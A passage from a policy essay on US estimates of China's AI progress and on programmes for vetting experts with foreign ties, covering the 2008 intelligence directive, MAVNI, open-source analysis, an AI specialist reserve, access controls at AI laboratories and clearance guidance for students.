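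The advisory also has a problem with dates. The agencies wrote that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek used several American models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 a month later, while those three American models came out in August and September 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1, which DeepSeek kept updating during 2025, but the newest American models would still fall outside the period they give. They also wrote that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic launched Fable 5 only 37 days before K3 appeared, which left time for little more than a final stage of training.

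None of this makes the main accusation false, and Anthropic's records support it. But readers could notice the muddled dates only because the agencies published the list. Far fewer people could have checked a secret report, and the experiments on secret labels suggest that they might have trusted it more.

Secret work matters most for detecting theft of a model itself. In July 2026 former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). If Chinese intelligence copied the weights of an unreleased American model, no test of a public Chinese model would reveal it, and every estimate in the table above would be irrelevant. Only counterintelligence officers would be likely to find out. Former officials can't cite the classified evidence in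 an open hearing, so the public has to take much of the warning on trust.

China protects its AI secrets partly by restricting its own researchers. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers not to visit the United States, for fear that they might reveal secrets or that Washington might detain them. The news site The Information reported that DeepSeek was limiting some employees' travel and holding their passports. These limits make an American with old friends in Chinese laboratories more valuable, because fewer of those friends will attend conferences in the United States. They also make her harder to approve for a security clearance, because she would have to visit China to see her friends, and Chinese officials have more reason to monitor what they tell her.

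### The cost of getting it wrong

Overestimating China could speed up a dangerous AI race. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of it are often unreliable. Two governments can therefore honestly disagree about who is ahead, and both might go to war expecting to win. They also fear that racing governments would cut corners on safety and lose control of AI. In their view, China does not yet appear bent on a race to superintelligence, although an official US commission advised Congress in 2024 to fund a project like the Manhattan Project. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI governance at Cambridge, made a similar argument in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025).

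Suppose an American company needs three months to test a new model for dangerous behaviour. If officials think China is eight months behind, they can insist on the tests. If they read that the gap is 3 percent and take that to mean a few weeks, they may let the company skip them. Fear of a missile gap similarly led the United States to build more missiles than it needed.

Better estimates might not slow the race much, however. American companies also race against each other, and they would have reason to hurry even if China had no AI industry. And the judgement that China isn't racing rests on the kind of evidence that makes the *Qiushi* essay hard to interpret, and Chinese leaders could change their minds before outsiders noticed.

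*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers what would happen if the US government took over the development of the most advanced AI. It proposes that such a project have a division to track rivals' progress and plan for events such as the theft of a model, and that the project's leaders stay willing to stop racing if they can't make the technology safe. The two proposals are linked, because leaders will find it hard to slow down if their own trackers keep telling them that China is about to win. Outsiders, such as those who had read DeepSeek's papers, would also be less able to correct trackers who see only secret reports.

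Underestimating China is also risky. Officials who believed Schmidt's 2024 estimate that the United States was two or three years ahead had less reason to hurry with export controls or with protecting laboratories from spies. Underestimating Chinese models today would matter most in hacking. A company can't take back a model's weights after publishing them, and users can remove the safeguards. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

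Once a closed American model can find a new kind of software flaw, the lag is roughly the time defenders have before anyone can download a model that does the same. If the British estimate of four to seven months is right for hacking, a hospital that plans on CAISI's eight months would finish its repairs one to four months late. Z.ai gave defenders two extra weeks by holding back GLM-5.3's weights.

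## Programmes that tried to admit experts and manage the risk

Overestimating and underestimating Chinese AI are both harmful, so governments have a reason to use people with foreign ties while limiting the damage any one of them could do. Two American attempts have a track record. One began in 2008 and covers citizens with relatives abroad. The other started soon afterwards and enlisted foreigners who spoke scarce languages. Most of the newer ideas are still proposals.

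### Citizens with relatives abroad

Anyone who reads the most sensitive American intelligence, known as sensitive compartmented information (SCI), needs a separate approval on top of a clearance. Until 2008, the rule was that an applicant's immediate family "must also be US citizens". A senior official could make an exception, but only for a "compelling need". An American-born analyst whose mother was still a Chinese citizen would have needed this exception.

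Mike McConnell, the Director of National Intelligence, replaced this rule on October 1, 2008. Agencies no longer had to show a compelling need, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DNI Directive Eases Clearance Restrictions on Foreign Ties*. Under ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directive 704* (2008), the head of an agency may admit a person with close foreign relatives or friends after finding that the specific risk is "manageable and acceptable". The agency records the approval as an exception and may watch the person more closely. Applicants must still be citizens, a requirement only the Director of National Intelligence can waive.

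McConnell wanted more officers with native languages and an understanding of other cultures, according to ODNI (2008). His personnel chief, Ron Sanders, told Federal News Radio that hiring first- and second-generation Americans had obvious advantages, Ramienski wrote for the station. In February of that year, another official had told Congress to expect more applications from "heritage" Americans, ClearanceJobs reported.

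Nobody seems to have published figures on whether those applications came or how many people got in. The government could at least count the people who got in, because the directive requires agencies to enter every exception in a shared database called Scattered Castles. Its other records are poor. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that ODNI's data on clearance times were too unreliable for oversight. RAND researchers studying racial bias in vetting could not compare outcomes because the government does not record applicants' race.

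Indirect evidence suggests that the change did less than McConnell hoped. Fourteen years after the directive, *Promoting Cultural Diversity in the Intelligence Community*, a paper by the Intelligence and National Security Alliance (INSA, 2022), reported that agencies often refused people whose foreign contacts investigators could not check. INSA's members include intelligence contractors who want to hire such people, so they had a reason to complain, but their explanation is plausible. If an investigator cannot interview neighbours in Chengdu, the file is incomplete, and the agency refuses the applicant because any doubt counts against them.

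Researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, heard similar complaints in 2022 from focus groups and a survey of about 120 people interested in national security jobs. One participant waited more than two years to be hired because of two overseas fellowships that the federal government had paid for. CNAS estimated that the federal government was spending about $25.6 million on such programmes. The participants were few and self-selected, so the study shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

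The directive can also make it hard to move between agencies. Intelligence agencies must accept each other's clearance decisions unless those decisions include an exception. If the CIA makes an exception for an analyst whose mother holds a foreign passport, other agencies do not have to accept its decision.

A counterintelligence officer would object that vetting can't manage risks it doesn't detect. Continuous vetting searches American records, which would not show a police visit to a cleared expert's mother in Chengdu. Some people with foreign ties have also done serious damage. In 2021 a judge sentenced Mariam Thompson, a Lebanese-born contract linguist with a Top Secret clearance, to 23 years in prison for giving the names of American informants to a man linked to Hezbollah. She did it because of a recent romantic attachment, which questions about her relatives when she applied might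 not have revealed.

INSA accepts that foreign intelligence services will target these employees. It recommends that security officers brief them early, stay in touch and make it easy to report an approach, because people who feel caught between a threatening foreign government and an unsympathetic American one are unlikely to say anything. The China scholar who reported being held in a hotel by security staff made the kind of report INSA wants to encourage. But there is little evidence that security officers hear about more approaches when they are friendlier, and INSA gives no figures.

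Pietrowicz (2025), in *Pick a Side*, wants stricter rules that would bar dual citizens from classified information. He is a State Department lawyer, writing in a personal capacity for a group that favours less immigration. The ban would do little about China, which does not recognise dual nationality and treats its citizens as having given up their Chinese nationality once they settle abroad and become Americans. INSA points out that making applicants renounce a nationality can also backfire, because handing back a passport at a foreign embassy may alert that country's spies to a new American official.

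### Foreigners with scarce languages

The second programme took people who were not citizens. American law lets the armed forces enlist foreigners without permanent residence if each enlistment is vital to the national interest. In November 2008 the Defense Secretary used this power to start a one-year trial called Military Accessions Vital to the National Interest (MAVNI), which offered fast citizenship to recruits with medical skills or scarce languages. The programme continued beyond the trial, and by July 2018 some 10,400 people had joined through it, many from Africa, China, India and Eastern Europe, according to Air Force Times (2018).

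The Pentagon began recruiting before it had worked out the vetting. In February 2010 James Clapper, then the Pentagon's intelligence chief, warned that recruits on active duty had not been screened, calling this "an unacceptable vulnerability". His warning appears in DoD OIG (2017), a report by the Pentagon's inspector general. The Pentagon then required the background investigation normally used for Top Secret clearances and told the services not to enlist recruits into jobs that required a clearance. It delayed the programme until May 2012 to put the new checks in place. The yearly target then rose from 1,500 recruits to 3,200 for 2015 and 5,200 for 2016, nearly all for the Army.

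The inspector general found shortfalls in how the services reviewed and monitored these recruits. Background investigations had turned up recruits with

- roommates linked to terrorist organisations,
- close and continuing contact with foreign intelligence services,
- weapons charges,
- a stated willingness to help their home country in a crisis.

These items are alarming, but the Pentagon blacked out most of the report before releasing it in 2022, including any figures on how many of the 10,000 recruits each item described. In 2017, Fox News' *'Infiltration' fears facing military immigrant program* had quoted anonymous officials who feared "foreign infiltration". The Army replied that it had followed the guidance in force at each stage and still saw great value in the programme.

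In September 2016 the Pentagon formally extended MAVNI but effectively froze it. It cut the Army's allotment to 1,200 recruits and capped each language at a tenth of the places, which allowed at most 120 Chinese speakers. Recruits could not hold a clearance until they had finished their first enlistment, although a June 2017 memo eased this rule, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. The Pentagon also applied new screening to people who had already signed up, but did not have the staff to carry it out. By May 2017 more than 1,000 recruits had lost their legal immigration status, mostly while waiting, according to the Migration Policy Institute. About 1,000 cases were still unresolved in July 2018, when Army Times (2018) reported the Pentagon's defence that some recruits had falsified records.

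Documented's *Heightened Security Checks for Foreign Military Recruits Leave Many in Limbo* (2019) describes Yulin Xiao, who came from China as an undergraduate, enlisted in the Army Reserve in 2016 and trained with her unit every month. The Army discharged her in June 2018 for "foreign ties", apparently because she kept in touch with her immediate family. Another Chinese recruit, identified as Chen in *These Recruits Were Promised Citizenship in Exchange for Military Service* (2021), signed up in 2016 and was still waiting in 2021. The Army told him in 2019 that a data breach had exposed the records of thousands of recruits. He was afraid to go home. The Army told a court that it had discharged 502 recruits, but it refused to discuss individual cases, the Los Angeles Times (2018) reported.

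Soldiers who had become citizens sued over the continuing checks, which applied even if they took civilian government jobs. The Pentagon argued that the checks depended on how the soldiers had enlisted, not on where they came from. In January 2019 Judge Thomas Zilly ruled in *Tiwari v. Mattis* that the policies discriminated by national origin. He ordered the Pentagon to stop searching intelligence files on these citizens every two years unless it had a specific reason to suspect one of them. Zilly noted that the Pentagon's witnesses knew of no MAVNI soldier who had been charged with espionage after becoming a citizen, according to WJCT's *Judge Orders Pentagon To Stop Discriminating Against Naturalized Citizen Soldiers* (2019).

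One non-citizen recruit did turn out to be a spy. Ji Chaoqun, a Chinese engineering student in Chicago, was already working for a senior Chinese intelligence officer when he joined the Army Reserve through MAVNI. According to the Justice Department, he denied any contact with a foreign government on his application and hid it again in an interview with an Army officer. FCW's *Chinese spy sentenced to 8 years in federal prison* (2023) reports that he planned to become a citizen, get a clearance and find a federal job in cybersecurity. A jury convicted him in 2022.

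The counterintelligence case against the programme rests on Ji. MAVNI advertised a quick route from a foreign student visa to citizenship, which a clearance requires, and Chinese intelligence already had an agent, Ji, at an American university who could use it. A rate of one known spy per 10,400 recruits is about five times the highest career-long rate estimated earlier for cleared Americans, though a rate based on one case means little.

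One reply is that a foreign intelligence service could also have used the other military routes to citizenship, which had alarmed the Pentagon less. The inspector general counted 109,321 service members who had become citizens through military service, and only about a tenth of them had come through MAVNI. The more practical reply is that citizenship and access to secrets are separate decisions, so the Army could have gained a Pashto interpreter or a nurse without giving her a security clearance. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *For More Effective Irregular Warfare, Bring Back the MAVNI Recruitment Program* argues that training adults in difficult languages is too slow to replace such recruits.

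The programme is therefore weak evidence about letting foreign-born experts see intelligence, since for most of its life the rules kept new recruits away from intelligence. It is better evidence of what happens when a programme outgrows its capacity for vetting. The Pentagon more than tripled its target in four years without enough people to do the checks, and recruits suffered when the backlog became embarrassing. A plan to bring in AI specialists could fail in the same way. The Pentagon does not appear to have reopened MAVNI by late 2026.

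### Experts who need no clearance

Analysts who work only from open sources have no access to secrets, so the government has no need to vet their friends. The Foreign Broadcast Information Service, a large US open-source operation, began monitoring foreign radio in 1941 and moved to the CIA after the war. It translated broadcasts, speeches and newspapers, and university libraries subscribed to much of its output, so professors and CIA analysts could debate the same *Pravda* articles. In 2005 the government turned the service into the Open Source Center. The public lost access at the end of 2013, but the CIA continued to run it under a later name.

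The case of Larry Chin, a CIA translator who spied for China, is a good argument for keeping open work separate from secret work. Chin could sell secrets because the CIA gave him classified documents as well as Chinese newspapers. In an office that handled only newspapers, he would have had little that Beijing wanted to buy.

Several people have proposed a replacement. In 2020 researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggested a national centre to analyse foreign science and technology, mostly from open sources. Members of Congress later introduced a bill to create an Open Translation Center, which would have translated and published official material from China, Russia and other countries. The nearest thing Washington has created since 2025 is the NIST centre that tests Chinese models. It can measure how well a model writes code, but it is not set up to identify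 who wrote an essay in *Qiushi* or whether ministers listen to the writer.

The usual counterintelligence objection is that publishing translations shows a rival what Americans find useful, and the rival then stops publishing it. Some evidence supports this. In 2023 Chinese data companies restricted foreigners' access to corporate and academic databases, and the Wall Street Journal reported that American think tanks' studies based on such sources were one reason. A public centre could also lead Chinese officials to plant misleading documents, knowing that Washington would read them.

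Closing its sources hurts China, however, because its own companies, universities and provincial officials need most of the same documents. A centre could also hold back a few especially useful ones and publish the rest, which would let outsiders catch mistakes, as they could with the muddled dates in the September 2026 advisory on distillation. Software has made translation much cheaper than it was in 2013, so the main expense would now be people who can choose what to translate and explain what a word such as *anquan* means in a particular speech.

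### Clearing outsiders before a crisis

Some work does require access to secrets. If a stolen model turned up on Chinese servers, officials would need outside specialists within days and would have to show them intelligence reports. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a 2025 report by the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), draws partly on interviews with people in government, industry and universities. It found that most specialists in AI security work outside government and that the government's fastest hiring routes take three to six months. A Secret clearance usually takes several months more, and a Top Secret clearance with access to sensitive compartmented information (SCI) can take over a year.

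The existing routes for bringing in specialists also work poorly. One lets agencies borrow staff from universities and non-profits but not from companies, where many of the specialists work. Another lets agencies hire consultants, but not for work that regular employees already do. Specialists at AI companies often own shares that create conflicts of interest, and most won't sell them for a few weeks' service. Many others are not citizens and so can't normally get a clearance.

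LawAI mainly proposes a national reserve of specialists whom the government would vet in advance, train together and call up in an emergency, with job protections like those of military reservists. It also suggests keeping experts on retainer and making more use of interim clearances, which agencies grant before an investigation is finished. Early access has precedents. Harvard's interviewers went to Germany in the early 1950s on temporary clearances, and the 2008 intelligence directive allows temporary access to SCI for up to a year, though only in emergencies or other exceptional circumstances.

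A reserve would add little to the vetting system's workload. Suppose, for illustration, that the government wanted 50 specialists in any crisis and that one in four reservists could come at short notice. It would need 200 cleared people. If a fifth left each year, it would have to vet 40 replacements, compared with the 668,000 decisions that DCSA made in a year. Vetting reservists in advance would be much better than trying to clear 50 strangers in the week after a theft.

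The objection is that foreign services could use a list of reservists to choose targets. Kyzer warns that these services already approach people through job offers and professional contacts. A reservist who spends eleven months of the year at a company, with foreign colleagues and outside income, is easier to approach than a CIA officer. Interim clearances would add to the risk because agencies would be giving people access to secrets before fully vetting them.

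Vetting people early would address the second worry by reducing the need for interim clearances in a crisis. The first is harder to address, because reservists will remember what they read even if agencies keep the list secret, show each of them only what the crisis requires and end their access afterwards. The risk is probably worth taking for an emergency that lasts weeks, but much less so for regular part-time work.

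LawAI's plan for an AI National Security Strategic Reserve sorts the specialists the government might need into eight categories, such as model evaluation and data forensics, but none of them covers knowledge of a foreign country's language or institutions. A team of excellent engineers could tell whether the stolen model was the original but might not know which Chinese office had the power to stop its spread. The reserve would also use ordinary clearance rules, so the engineer who phones his parents in China every week would probably not be admitted. If its designers want China specialists in the reserve, they could decide now how to treat foreign ties, which would leave months to check them.

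### Access inside AI laboratories

Most experts on Chinese AI in the United States work at companies and universities. Companies hold secrets too, such as the weights of unreleased models, and in June 2026 the government treated their foreign staff as a security problem. On June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreigner, anywhere, use two of its models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it cut them all off, and its foreign employees also lost access. The department lifted the order on June 30. Khawam and Schnabel recount the episode to argue that companies need a settled way to decide which employees may use what.

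These programmes start from export controls. Under American rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Companies that make chips or aircraft have complied for decades by writing technology control plans, which specify who may see what, how the company checks those people and how it logs their work. For some transfers, regulations on military technology already use a test of "substantive contacts", under which nationality alone does not rule a person out. The employer looks at regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, and business ties.

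Khawam and Schnabel would match the checks to the harm an employee could do:

- Most staff would need only a check of their immigration status and of government lists.
- People who use unreleased models, or test whether a model can help with hacking or biological weapons, would go through a review of their substantive contacts.
- The few who could copy a model's weights or switch off its safeguards would face something close to a government clearance, with a long questionnaire and continuous vetting.

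They also suggest logging employees' questions to an internal model and its answers, because a model can produce controlled information that isn't in any stored file.

AI companies could not easily manage without foreign staff. About 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad, according to figures that Khawam and Schnabel cite, and 72 percent of those educated in China work at American institutions. If the US government drove them out, many would go to Chinese laboratories, which are recruiting.

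A counterintelligence officer could accept all those figures and still object that an AI laboratory's best secrets may be ideas. A researcher can remember a training method that took a company a year to find, and explain it over dinner in Shenzhen without copying a file or leaving a record in a log. Chinese law also requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work. Judging people by their contacts instead of their nationality may change less than it seems to, because few Chinese researchers have lost all contact with people in China. Like Guideline B, a test based on contacts penalises the friendships that make someone well informed.

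The reply is that excluded researchers would take the same ideas to China, and would have a grievance. Sorting staff by access also limits the contacts test to those who could do serious damage, whereas a ban would cover everyone. This argument seems right for most jobs but is less convincing at the top access level, where the law already treats Chinese staff differently. The general policy is to refuse licences to share military technology with Chinese nationals, so Khawam and Schnabel expect companies to keep Chinese nationals off some weapons tests altogether. Nobody has published results from an access-based scheme at an AI company, or figures on leaks from the older schemes in other industries.

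Their plan also has a fairness problem. If a California employer hires an outside firm to investigate a job applicant, state law entitles the applicant to request the report. One witness told a Senate committee that this stops companies from checking for foreign influence, because they should not show a suspected agent the evidence against them. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government do the sensitive checks and send the company only a recommendation, which a 2026 presidential memorandum on AI and national security may make possible. But an employee the government advised against might have as little chance to respond as diplomats once had under the State Department's assignment restrictions.

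### Telling students what raises concern

The simplest proposal is to explain the rules better. The US-China Education Trust wants agencies to tell students more about clearances and give them some idea of which activities in China could cause trouble. It concedes that the government could not draw up an ideal set of criteria for studying in China.

The government has moved a little way towards this. In June 2026 RAND published *Personnel Vetting 101 Applicant Toolkit* (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, 2026), a guide for applicants that was written for the government but is not official policy. It tells applicants that there is "no country blacklist" and explains which foreign contacts to report. The questionnaire covers foreigners with whom the applicant has close or continuing ties of affection, influence, common interests or obligation. The guide advises applicants who don't know a friend's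 employer or date of birth to explain the gap, and usually not to contact the friend to ask.

That is sensible advice, but it doesn't tell a student much about her chances. There is no blacklist, yet an applicant with relatives in China carries a "very heavy burden" of persuasion. The guide tells the applicant from the first section to list her classmates at Chinese AI laboratories, and not whether weekly messages to them will sink her. More candid guidance could draw on the published decisions. It might tell students that

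- no published Defense Department decision has turned on study in China alone, while parents living there have often been decisive;
- friends matter more if they work for the state or in sensitive technology, and an applicant who can describe each friendship in detail is better off than one who can't;
- anyone who offers money for essays on politics and then suggests a government career may be an intelligence officer, as Glenn Shriver found;
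- hiding a contact is usually worse than having one.

Counterintelligence officers might fear that if Washington explained which backgrounds pass, Chinese intelligence could choose recruits to match and coach them on what to say. But the clearance criteria and hundreds of decisions are already public, and a professional service can interpret them more easily than a twenty-year-old can. Guidance about behaviour, such as taking money or hiding contacts, would help Chinese intelligence least, because a spy has to do some of those things. A student who recognises the kind of approach Shriver missed is also more likely to report it.

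Agencies could go further by publishing short anonymous accounts of people they cleared, since students now hear mostly about refusals and contested cases. Students would learn more from twenty approvals of applicants with friends in Beijing, including the details that affected each decision, than from another assurance that each case is different. It would also be useful to know if an agency could not find twenty.
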